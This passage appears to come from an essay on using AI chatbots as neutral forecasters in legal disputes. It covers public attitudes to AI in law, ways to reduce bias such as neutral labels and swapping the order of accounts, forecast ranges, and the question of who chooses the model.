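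People may also object to AI as the neutral party. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* (Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy) reviews research on attitudes to AI in law, which finds that people tend to value AI for its consistency, accuracy and impartiality, and human decision-makers for their empathy and willingness to listen. Much of this research predates current models, but it suggests that people may accept an AI forecast more readily than an AI mediator.

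The file should include both sides' accounts, and each side should have a chance to answer the other's. Neutral labels for the two sides make it harder for the model to favour whoever is typing. Asking the question again with the accounts in reverse order would show whether the order affects the answer. Each side could also privately list the weaknesses in its own case before seeing the forecast. Sundem writes in the Scientific American post that listing weaknesses helped "a bit" in Loewenstein's research, and that writing an essay about the other side's point of view did not work. The 1997 results suggest that listing weaknesses had a larger effect than Sundem describes.

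Asking for a range is better, because a single figure looks more certain than it is, but a wide range leaves more room for self-serving bias. If the forecast is 0.4 to 0.6, a plaintiff who believes the top figure and a defendant who believes the bottom one are $20,000 apart, which is just close enough to settle. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, they could be $40,000 apart. The two sides should therefore also ask which facts would change the forecast. If the plaintiff's chance is 0.3 when a disputed email is genuine and 0.7 when it is fake, they know to investigate the email.

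Several chatbots that make similar errors would produce too narrow a range of forecasts, so the actual win rate for similar claims is a better check. The disputants should also see the forecast themselves, because in Mexico City forecasts had no detectable effect when the worker was absent.

Agreeing on a model first offers less protection when one side knows the models much better than the other. An insurer with hundreds of similar claims may know which model tends to undervalue them, and propose that one. A court or conciliation service could choose the model instead, after testing it on decided cases of the same kind.
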